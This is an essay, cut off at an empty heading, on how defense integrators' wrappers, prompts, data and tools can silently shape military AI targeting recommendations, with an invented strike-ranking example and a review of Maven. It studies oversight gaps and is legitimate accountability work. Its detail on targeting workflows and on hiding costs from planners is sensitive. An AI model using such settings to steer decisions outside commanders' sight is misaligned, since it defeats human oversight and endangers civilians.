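# Defense Integrators as Hidden Principals in Military AI Systems

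## Who gives a military AI agent its instructions

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama, on which other companies build products. Armed forces rarely use one on its own. A defense integrator is a company that builds such a model into a military product and adds its own software, called the wrapper. The wrapper consists of standing instructions, database connections, filters and user interfaces. The soldier, analyst or planner who types a question sees the model and wrapper as a single system, and usually cannot tell which one shaped the answer.

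Many of these products are decision-support systems: the software analyses, ranks or recommends, and a human formally decides. Some also work as agents, pursuing a task over several steps and calling other programs. Either way, the system treats some outcomes as losses, such as lost hours, spent ammunition or dead civilians, and gives each a weight. Someone chooses these losses and weights, deliberately or by leaving a default unchanged. In economics, a principal is a party whose instructions or interests an agent should serve. The obvious principal of a military system is the state that fields it and answers for the result, but the integrator could be another. If the integrator shapes what the system pursues and nobody recognises it as one of the parties the system serves, it is a hidden principal.

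Three American integrators matter most here. Palantir sells governments data-analysis platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces use for intelligence and targeting. Anduril builds drones, sensors and the command software that links them. Scale AI began by labelling training data for AI companies and now also adapts models for defense customers.

### From the question to the screen

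Suppose a planner at a division headquarters types a request to compare and rank the ways to close the enemy's supply road by Friday. The layers this request passes through are typical of this kind of product, though a particular classified system may divide the work differently.

The developer is the company that trained the foundation model. Long before the planner uses the model, training determines what it can do and which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, changes how the model answers. Developers fine-tune models, but integrators can too. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of Scale AI, which fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 for national security work.

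When the planner submits a question, the wrapper puts a system prompt in front of it. The integrator usually writes these standing instructions, and the user normally does not see them. A prompt might tell the model to answer as a staff officer and to offer three courses of action (the alternative plans that a staff compares before a commander decides). It might also tell the model to prefer the fastest, which gives speed extra weight before the planner has asked anything.

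The next layer connects the model to data. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a private library of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, and the model answers from both. Several suppliers can share this layer. A company called Unstructured cleans and converts an agency's files for the library, Arize AI monitors the pipeline for errors, and Ask Sage sells the interface. The state also shapes this layer, because its clearance rules limit what a given analyst's library may contain. For the planner, the important questions are whether the library holds anything about the village beside the road and whether the search returns it. The agent can weigh harm to the village, well or badly, only if its data, prompt or tools bring that harm to its attention.

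The model may then call tools, which are separate programs such as a route planner or a fuel calculator. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI or the application's developer sends the model a message listing the available tools. An integrator that supplies a fuel calculator but no tool for estimating civilian presence will get recommendations with precise fuel figures but no calculated estimate of civilian presence.

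Guardrails, the rules or filters that block or alter certain requests, answers or actions, can sit inside or outside the model. The developer trains some into the model, and the integrator or the agency can add others. Finally, ordinary software ranks and displays the result. It can reorder the plans, drop those below some threshold and choose which columns appear. If it displays only three plans, the commander will probably never learn of a fourth. The integrator designs this software, with varying input from the customer.

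### Why the developers needed intermediaries

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Meta and Anthropic opened their models to US defense and intelligence agencies in 2024, and that both relied on government contractors to meet security and procurement requirements. Meta named fourteen partners, including Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI. Anthropic offered Claude through a platform that Palantir built and Amazon Web Services hosted. Until Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks, which German credits to Palantir's secure software and Amazon's cloud.

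Secrecy explains part of this arrangement. Intelligence agencies share secrets only with people who need to know them, and a model trained on all of an agency's files could repeat any of them to anyone who asked the right question. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, told German that compartments would then go "out the window". So the suppliers keep the secrets in walled-off libraries outside the model, and often delete the questions and answers when a session ends. This is sensible security, but it also means that much of the model's input depends on choices made in the wrapper, which the developer may not be able to see at all.

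The Pentagon runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, which launched in December 2025 and drew more than a million users. As of April 2026, it handled only unclassified work and could not search secret databases, unlike products from Palantir, Scale AI and Ask Sage.

### Formal and real authority

A commander can reject any recommendation, but what the wrapper contains can still affect how much control the state has. Economists study this kind of situation as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to someone who knows more about it and wants something slightly different. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Whoever has the information tends to have real authority.

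In their model a subordinate looks for projects and proposes one. The principal can study the options herself, at a cost. If she learns enough, she picks her own favourite. If she does not, she accepts the proposal, because choosing blindly could land her with something much worse. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her best project, $E$ the probability that she becomes informed, $e$ the probability that the subordinate does, and $g_P(E)$ what her own study costs. The remaining term, $\alpha$, measures congruence: the share of $B$ that she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. The subordinate effectively decides with probability $(1-E)e$.

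In an invented example, a staff has time to check one recommendation in ten properly ($E = 0.1$), and the system finds a workable plan nine times in ten ($e = 0.9$). The system's proposal then settles the matter in 81% of cases, although the staff could overrule every one. If congruence ($\alpha$) is 0.8, the staff gets about 75% of the best achievable value, before subtracting the effort of its own checking, compared with 10% if it worked alone. If congruence is 0.5, the staff gets about 51%. Accepting the system's proposals is rational in both cases, as it is for any $\alpha$ above zero, so a long run of accepted recommendations is weak evidence that the system's goals match the state's.

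Aghion and Tirole list conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority, and several of them apply to a headquarters at war, including overload, urgency and oversight shared by several superiors. They also note that a principal who waits for the finished report before looking into the matter may have to accept it for lack of time. The subordinate in their model is a person with private benefits, such as showing off ability or saving effort. An integrator has similar interests, such as a smooth demonstration or a renewed contract, but the fit is imperfect because the integrator influences the planner indirectly, through whatever it built into the agent that makes the proposals. A subordinate's real authority can also help the principal, because in the model it encourages the subordinate to find good projects.

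### Whose instructions come first

Developers have written down how a model should rank the people who give it instructions. These rankings have no separate place for a state.

| Rank | Anthropic's term | OpenAI's term | Likely occupant in a military product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Anthropic | root and system | the developer |
| Middle | operator | developer | the integrator, or a government office that builds its own product |
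| Lower | user | user | the planner at the screen |
| No commands by default | conversational inputs | tool outputs, quoted text | documents in the library |

OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on its models. Readers could mistake this for the company that trained the models, so "application builder" is clearer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses "operator" for the companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. They communicate with Claude mainly through the system prompt. Claude should treat them roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, which includes following unexplained instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss current weather, Claude should comply even when a customer asks, on the assumption that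 the airline does not want to appear to be predicting delays. A military operator might similarly tell an agent to leave a topic out of a planning summary, and the omission could be harmful even if the reason for it was equally innocent.

Anthropic does limit what operators can instruct Claude to do. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. It should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, and operators may not turn it against users' basic interests or have it cause significant harm to third parties. It is much less clear how this last limit applies to lawful combat, where harm is intended. The document is also written for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

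Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. A general typing into Palantir's interface is a user, and Palantir is the operator if it wrote the system prompt. If their instructions genuinely conflict, Claude should lean towards Palantir's, within the limits above. Claude should also assume that the general might not see Palantir's instructions and so might not know about the conflict.

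OpenAI uses much the same order: root rules that nobody can override, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines that context alone can displace. The company revised its Model Spec in December 2025 and again on August 18, 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this ranking in either update. The Model Spec acknowledges that users may be unaware of the developer's messages and may have different goals from the developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that explicit instructions can override. The promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity covers the company's own products, such as ChatGPT.

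OpenAI gives application builders this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors in an open market. A planner on a classified network generally cannot switch to another product.

The bottom row of the table may matter more than it seems to, because whether a state has given the model an order depends on where the integrator puts the state's text. A defense ministry's lawyers might draft rules on civilian harm, which the integrator then files in the searchable library. Under Anthropic's ranking, the model should take instructions inside a document into account as information but need not obey them. OpenAI also gives them no authority by default, although since October 2025 its text has said that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as carrying implicit authority. If the integrator instead pastes the same rules into the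 system prompt, they rank above anything the planner types. The state wrote the rules in both cases and may well believe it has given an order.

These are statements of intent, and both companies say that their models do not always behave accordingly.

### Contractor or principal

An integrator can write the system prompt that gives a model its standing instructions, but it may only be writing down what its military customer wants. Military customers write requirements, test products before accepting them, authorise them for use on their networks, and can cancel the contract. A program office may have dictated the system prompt line by line. If so, the instructions are the state's, and it is a mistake to call the integrator a principal of any kind, because it is a contractor carrying out a specification. A supplier also has good commercial reasons not to slip in preferences that its customer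 would resent.

How much this reading covers depends on how far down the specification reaches. Aghion and Tirole assume that the parties cannot describe future projects in a contract, so that the contract can only settle who has the right to choose. Something similar probably holds for software. A requirement for "ranked courses of action" does not fix how many hours of delay should offset one more expected civilian death. An engineer has to pick a value, or let the model's training supply one, and needs no ulterior motive to do it. My guess would be that most real products contain settings of both sorts, some that the state dictated and some that it never thought about, which makes it hard to say anything useful about "the integrator" wholesale. It is better to take one setting at a time and ask:

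1. Who chose it? A contract, a requirements document or a change log could answer this. A company's general description of its product usually cannot.
2. Who could see it? The planner, the program office and an outside investigator may have quite different access, and a setting that the program office approved can still be invisible to the planner who relies on it.
3. Did it change a recommendation? The direct test is to run the same request again with only that setting altered.

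Very little of this is publicly known for live military systems. No system prompt from such a deployment appears to be public. German describes the layers and the firms that supply them in fairly close detail but gives no prompt, and a Pentagon official declined to discuss the specific software architecture of GenAI.mil, even though that platform is unclassified. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own documents for anyone to read and reuse. OpenAI encourages application builders to be similarly open about how they adapt a model's behaviour but does not require it. The rerun that the third question calls for requires access to the system itself, so outside researchers have to use commercial models and invented scenarios instead.

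## A worked example: one model, several wrappers, different recommendations

An invented case makes it possible to rerun a request on paper with one setting altered. Suppose that the planner's supply road runs past a village, and that the agent has three courses of action to compare: a heavy strike now, a small strike at night, or jamming the convoys' communications and waiting. The numbers are as invented as the road. On an arbitrary common scale, the options have these values and costs:

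| | Heavy strike | Night strike | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Civilian harm | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Time and munitions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliation | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent takes each option's military value, subtracts the costs, and recommends the option with the highest score:

$$S(x) = V(x) - \sum_{i \in K} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the military value of option $x$, $c_i(x)$ is its cost of type $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that type of cost. $K$ is the set of visible costs, meaning those that reach the agent through its data, prompt or tools. A cost outside $K$ does not lower the score, however large it is.

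*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) sets out the theory behind additive scores like this one. Adding the terms makes sense only if the acceptable trade-off between any two does not depend on the levels of the others. This condition may well fail in war, where retaliation could matter far more to a force that is already short of munitions. The formula is still useful for seeing what each setting does.

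With every penalty visible and every weight at 1, the night strike scores highest with 3 points, against 2 for jamming and 1 for the heavy strike. The adversary then announces that it will hit back hard after any strike. The retaliation penalty rises to 5 for the heavy strike and 4 for the night strike, and stays at 0 for jamming. Jamming now scores highest, so the threat has deterred the strike.

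Now suppose that the integrator changes the wrapper, while the model and the planner's question stay the same.

| Wrapper | Heavy strike | Night strike | Jamming | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All costs at weight 1, before the threat | 1 | 3 | 2 | Night strike |
| All costs at weight 1, after the threat | −2 | 0 | 2 | Jamming |
| No retaliation data, before or after the threat | 3 | 4 | 2 | Night strike |
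| No retaliation data, civilian harm at weight ¼ | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2 | Heavy strike |
| No retaliation data, civilian harm at weight ¼ and capped at 3 | excluded | 5.5 | 2 | Night strike |
| All costs at weight 1, after the threat, tool offers only strikes | −2 | 0 | absent | Night strike |

### What the planner could notice

Without retaliation data, the scores are the same before and after the adversary announces its threat. A planner who runs the request both times may notice the identical numbers and suspect that something is missing, but a planner who runs it only once has much less to go on. If the screen has no column for retaliation, the planner has to think of it unprompted. If the column shows a zero, the planner cannot tell whether no retaliation is expected or the system has no data. The omission need not be deliberate, since a database that nobody updated has the same effect. Missing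 data is one of the issues in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Underweighting is harder to spot because the planner sees a civilian harm of 6 beside the heavy strike and reasonably assumes that it counted in full. At a quarter weight, it took only 1.5 points off the strike's score. A planner who can also see the total score could work out the weight. If the screen shows only the ranking, the planner can tell from the heavy strike's first place only that the weight is below 0.75, the point at which the two strikes tie.

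A cap rules out any option with civilian harm above 3, whatever its military value. Harm within the cap still counts at whatever weight the wrapper gives it, so the cap restores the night strike as the recommendation but doesn't correct the weighting. If the night strike's expected harm rose from 2 to 3, full scoring before the threat would put it level with jamming, at 2 points each. The capped agent would lower its score from 5.5 to 5.25 and still recommend it. A cap is easy to notice if the software reports that a limit excluded the heavy strike, but not if it drops the option silently.

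When the tool offers only strikes, every score is correct. The agent counts every cost in full and still recommends a night strike worth 0, because jamming, worth 2, is not on the list. An auditor checking the weights would find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the planner has to know independently that jamming was possible. An experienced officer probably would know that, but might not know about an asset that belongs to another service.

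Four of the six rows end in the night strike, so a sensible-looking recommendation is poor evidence of a sound wrapper. A program office that tested only the situation before the threat would get the night strike from the complete wrapper, the one without retaliation data, the capped one and the one that offers only strikes, and would have no reason to reject any of them.

### Threats that never reach the agent

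A threat makes an action more costly, but it can change this agent's recommendation only if the added cost is visible to the agent and carries enough weight. If retaliation has weight $r$ and the other costs keep full weight, the night strike scores $4 - 4r$ after the threat and jamming scores 2, so the agent switches to jamming only if $r$ is above ½. (If $r$ were above 2, it would have recommended jamming before the threat.) To make jamming outscore the night strike, the adversary must raise the retaliation cost of that strike above $2/r$, which is 2 at full weight and 8 at a quarter weight. If the weight is zero or the agent has no data on retaliation, no threat is large enough to change the recommendation.

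Even a visible and fully weighted threat can fail to change the recommendation if the wrapper discounts something else. If the wrapper restores the retaliation data at weight 1 but keeps civilian harm at a quarter, then after the threat the heavy strike scores 2.5, the night strike 1.5 and jamming 2. The agent recommends the heavy strike, as it did before the threat, because the discount on civilian harm keeps that option's score highest despite the retaliation.

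The adversary sees only that the strike came despite its threat. It may conclude that the threat was too small, that the state did not believe it, or that the state values the road highly. It is unlikely to guess first that the agent lacked a data feed. The natural responses are to threaten more or to carry out the threat so that the next one is credible, but neither changes the agent's score, because the agent has no retaliation data. The state suffers retaliation that its agent did not account for, and both sides probably end up worse off than if the agent had taken the threat into account.

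An adversary who suspects the problem has to gamble. Let $p$ be the chance that the threat registers, $L$ what the adversary saves if the strike does not happen, and $k$ what it costs the adversary to retaliate as promised. A threat that it means to honour is then worth making only if

$$pL > (1-p)k$$

Doubt about the other side's software lowers $p$, which makes threats less attractive compared with moves that do not depend on anyone's software, such as striking first. Promises have the same weakness, because an agent without retaliation data does not factor in an offer to hold back.

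Immunity to threats can be an advantage in bargaining, since it is pointless to threaten someone whom threats cannot sway. But the other side has to know about the immunity, and integrators do not publish their wrappers.

This assumes that people follow the ranking. A commander who has read the adversary's announcement can choose jamming regardless of the ranking. The risk is greatest when staff are overloaded, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and accept most proposals without studying the alternatives.

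### Inferring weights from choices

An integrator could have the language model describe the options and have ordinary software compute this sum, so that anyone with access to the code could read the weights. If the model ranks the options itself, it does not compute the sum, and researchers have to infer the weights from its repeated choices, much as economists infer what a hotel guest would pay for a better view.

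They usually assume that the model picks the higher-scoring option most of the time, and more reliably as the gap grows. In the common logit version, the probability of choosing option $a$ over option $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(a)-S(b))}}$$

When every cost counts, the night strike leads the heavy strike by two points, so the agent would pick it in 88% of choices between the two. To infer an agent's weights, researchers vary the costs, collect many choices, and find the weights that make those choices most likely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that this recovers only the ratios between weights, because scaling the weights and the randomness together leaves the predictions unchanged. They applied the method to four medical diagnosis tasks. The models they tested, including versions of GPT-5 and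 DeepSeek R1, were fairly consistent but were poor at describing the weights their choices implied and at adopting weights on request. Asking an agent how heavily it counts civilian harm is therefore not a substitute for testing it.

Newer models seem to take instruction better. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used 1,248 variants of written emergency cases and 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. A decision-maker who minimises expected cost should refer the patient when that probability exceeds

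$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FN}$ is the cost of missing an emergency and $c_{FP}$ the cost of an unnecessary referral. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is one in eleven. Comparing each model's referrals with its own probabilities therefore reveals the ratio it acts on. When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied one varied widely with the model and even with the amount of reasoning. The researchers then added a plain-language sentence saying how much worse one error was than the other, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Most GPT and DeepSeek configurations with reasoning switched on followed the instruction closely. Claude models moved in the right direction but less far, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved without reasoning.

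This is probably the closest published analogue to an integrator setting a weight, and it involves a real product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier test, while the models Yamin and colleagues ran could all rank the cases well. Telling GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without increasing unnecessary referrals. The researchers could not determine what the service's configuration contributed, because its system prompt and safeguards are not public. A single ratio between the two errors also did not explain all of the shortfall.

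A wrapper can change how a model weighs outcomes without stating any weights. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms. Llama 3.3 70B chose as if access to the hotel's club were worth HK$1,874 a night. The prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails at some length. When the researchers cut that description, the implied value fell to HK$864. Adding three past bookings in which the user had taken the more expensive room multiplied the club's implied value by 6 to 10, depending on the model. By analogy, an interface that describes military benefits in a paragraph and civilian harm in a single figure could tilt a ranking even though nobody set a weight for either.

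Some models give hardly any weight to what the options offer. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models choose between ways of running an emergency department in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Adding waiting times and opening hours to presentation order improved predictions of the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. Reusens and colleagues found that several small models picked the first option whatever it offered, and excluded them. A military unit with a poor connection may have to run a small model locally. The order in which the wrapper lists the plans could then affect the model's recommendation more than any instruction about harm.

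Researchers disagree about how stable larger models' weights are. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that models' choices fit a coherent utility function, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives similar evidence from seven models. Their fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, although the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do. By contrast, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that one model's repeated choices mix several different rankings. If an agent put the heavy strike first in half its runs and jamming first in the other half, a single fitted weight would match neither ranking.

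The setting in which a model is asked a question also affects its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the same questions either on their own or as part of a task such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. In the part of the study that compared 50 outcomes, the broad order of preferences held across contexts, but the exchange rates changed, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another. The median rate shifted by a factor of 2.47 between contexts.

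In the invented case, dividing the weight on civilian harm by 2.47 would reduce it from 1 to about 0.4, which is enough to change the pre-threat recommendation from the night strike to the heavy strike, with or without retaliation data. Nobody has measured whether a military framing changes that weight by that much, although every military wrapper puts the model in some kind of military context.

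### System prompts under test

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond differently when a fact about the user's identity, such as a religion or a political view, is in the system prompt rather than the user's own message. In the first experiment, the models described each of 50 identity groups to users from each group, and a classifier scored how negative the descriptions were. The researchers measured how much each group's score varied with the audience. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet this spread was 0.335 wider when the identity was in the system prompt, the largest difference they found, while in GPT-4o mini the position made practically no difference.

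Their second experiment is closer to staff work. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources, including disaster response and organ transplants. In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second- and third-ranked candidates depending on where the prompt stated that the user was Black. The user's race should have been irrelevant, because the user was only asking for help with the ranking.

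The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of position. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not, so some of the difference may come from the wording. This weakens the claim about position more than the concern about integrators, who also choose the wording. Neumann and colleagues also point out that a company adding its own system prompt often cannot see the prompts others have added, so it may be unable to trace a skewed ranking to its source.

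These were models from 2024, but newer ones also respond to their system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt across eight kinds of instruction, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, with three levels of detail. They then separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, $d'$, from its general reluctance to refuse, $c$:

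$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more of both safe and unsafe requests. Average $c$ was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models showed a drop in the same direction. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in $c$ that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. More detailed instructions made the models refuse more without making them reliably better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

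If this carries over to ranking plans, a system prompt would more easily change how much weight an agent gives a harm than improve its ability to recognise one. The evidence for the strongest models is thin, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. They also used a language model to classify the answers, and a human checker agreed with 69% of its labels in a sample of 105.

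These tests did not involve military decisions, which other researchers have studied in simulated crises, and they do not show what integrators write. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyzed 407 leaked or reconstructed commercial system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the text was operational specification, and language about values or refusals was much rarer. If military prompts are similar, an official will probably not find a number in them for the weight on civilian harm. The official would have to look at which data and tools the prompt mentions and how it describes and orders the options, then run the same request with those details changed.

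## Palantir's Maven Smart System

More than 100,000 people in the US military use the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. Palantir publishes documentation for the products it sells to armed forces, and a Pentagon official has demonstrated Maven on stage. The documentation and demonstration show where a cost could enter the system or drop out of it, but not which settings any particular headquarters has chosen.

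### From drone footage to a program of record

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage automatically. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the project began because analysts who watched screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Maven now also combines many data feeds on a shared map, tracks targets and recommends available weapons.

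In May 2024 the Defense Department gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the department raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

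On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget, which makes it hard to remove. According to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Project Maven had already become a program of record in 2023 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The Pentagon declined to explain how the two transitions differ.

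Feinberg's memo moved Maven's administration from the NGA to Stanley's office and sent future contracts through the Army. It also made the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate responsible for authorising the system. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". He also told the directorate to adjust the timetable if any step would harm delivery to users.

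The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline, but Maven has kept spreading. A Pentagon official counted about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, after the US campaign against Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Terrill (2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*) reports that all Marine Corps commands have had access since October 1. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Poland bought Maven in late November to support military decisions, according to Adamowski (2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

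### Objects, links and actions

Maven can count only what its data describes. Palantir organises data in what it calls the Ontology, which represents real things and the connections between them. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* explains that each database row becomes an object, each column becomes a property of that object, and relationships become links. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* compares these elements to nouns, and the actions that people or software can carry out to verbs.

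In the invented supply road example, the village would be an object, its population a property, and its position beside the road a link. Sending a drone to look at it would be an action. If nobody has created an object for the village, or the database behind it is ten years old, the agent will not count the harm there properly, however well the model reasons. The available actions matter too. If the Ontology has an action for requesting an air strike but none for requesting jamming, the agent could mention jamming in a sentence but could not add it to the workflow alongside the strikes.

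Palantir provides places to record civilian harm. The object types in its *Common Interfaces Across Domains* include a Collateral Concern List, whose candidates can be points or shapes on a map, and a Collateral Damage Assessment. In US military usage, an assessment with that name normally comes after a strike, and staff make a separate estimate beforehand. None of the listed object types has "estimate" in its name, although the estimate could be a property of another object, and customers can map their own data into the Ontology. The object types show that the software can store information about civilian harm, but not that Maven stores it or that anything uses this information when ranking targets.

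Permissions can also hide possible harm from the planner. Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes security rules that apply across tens of thousands of humans and agents, each with different access. If a report of refugees in the village has a marking that the agent's account lacks, the agent's recommendation will not account for the refugees. The state writes most of these rules, usually for good reasons. The planner would still need an on-screen notice that the system had withheld a document, because they couldn't otherwise tell that the answer was incomplete.

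### Language models on Palantir's platform

Palantir connects language models to the Ontology through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. AIP Logic, a tool in AIP, lets a builder create a function around a language model with little or no code. The builder writes the prompt and decides what the model may look up and which actions it may use. An instruction to prefer the fastest plan would go here, so a builder can use this layer to change how much a factor counts as well as to hide a plan's drawbacks.

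The emergency-care experiment by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggests that the choice of model can also change how much weight a consideration gets. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how heavily civilian harm counts, even if the prompt stayed the same.

Palantir's 2023 demonstration of AIP used small open models, which anyone can download and retrain. They included Dolly-v2-12b, Flan-T5XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, fine-tuned on an unspecified dataset. In the fictional scenario, an analyst received an alert about enemy forces, asked for details, sent a drone to look and then requested three courses of action. Such a request does not require the system to include an option other than attack. AI News (2023) reported that AIP's security features let the customer define limits on the models.

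Such limits are easier to inspect than fine-tuning. An open model can run entirely on the customer's network, where its original developer cannot observe it, and the training examples are the only reliable record of what it learned there. If Palantir holds those examples, the state has to get them from Palantir. The state can also retrain the model itself. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* describes tools the company offers customers for retraining their own private models and auditing the results.

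Palantir became the main channel through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude, and remained so during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." His statement is good evidence that Palantir runs the layer between the model and the military, but much weaker evidence that it chooses the goals the model pursues there. If a government team writes the prompt on Palantir's stack, the government is the operator in Anthropic's sense, and Palantir is closer to an infrastructure provider.

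Karp also said that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use these products against foreign adversaries, but he favours limits on their use inside the United States. The Pentagon's current leaders want much the same freedom abroad. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this suggests high congruence between integrator and customer, at least on this question and with this administration. A later government or a foreign customer might want tighter limits than Karp does, but it would be using software that Palantir built for the Pentagon's needs.

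Palantir tells commercial customers in its documentation that no employee of an outside model provider can see their prompts or the model's answers, and that the provider deletes both immediately. A classified deployment may have different terms, although they are unlikely to be more open. Customers have good reason to want this guarantee, but it also means that only Palantir and the customer, and not a developer such as Anthropic, could notice a prompt that told the model to leave something out. AIP keeps audit records, which a customer who suspected a problem could search.

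### From a detection to a weapon

Stanley demonstrated Maven at a Palantir event in March 2026. He began with a map that combined several data feeds, which users can switch on and off. With three clicks, he turned an object on the map into what he called a detection, which then moved into a workflow. The next stage produced possible courses of action, including the aircraft or other asset best suited to strike the target. Users can select one and send it for execution from the same system. Stanley said this originally took hours, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

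A former senior defense official, speaking to DefenseScoop, dismissed the video of this as an "extended Palantir commercial". The video does leave out most of what happens between the clicks. Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a similar sequence in more detail. The brochure does not mention Maven, so the two may differ, but the stages match closely.

Target Workbench displays targets as cards on a board. Each column is a stage, from identification through execution to the assessment of damage, and users move a card across the board as its status changes. Several settings affect which cards get there and what happens to them:

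- The unit's list of high-payoff targets determines what users can add to the board. Under US Army doctrine these are the targets whose loss would contribute most to the success of the unit's own plan.
- A no-strike list can show protected sites near a target.
- Rules can require particular approvals for sensitive targets or in sensitive places.
- Warnings can show that the intelligence on a target is getting old.

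The no-strike list is the most obvious place for the system to take civilian harm into account. Palantir writes that its platform "supports" these lists, which means that somebody has to connect one and keep it current. The brochure does not specify whether a match blocks the target or only marks it on the screen, a difference that matters a lot when staff are in a hurry. Approval rules also depend on data, because the software can require an extra signature for a sensitive building only if a record identifies it as sensitive. Such records are one of the issues in the strike on the school in Minab.

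The officer who approves a target also depends on what its record contains. When a program creates a target through Palantir's published interface, it can attach the reasoning behind the detection, but the field is optional. A customer could make it compulsory. Otherwise, an officer might have to approve a target with no record of why a person or an algorithm had identified it.

### What the ranking optimises

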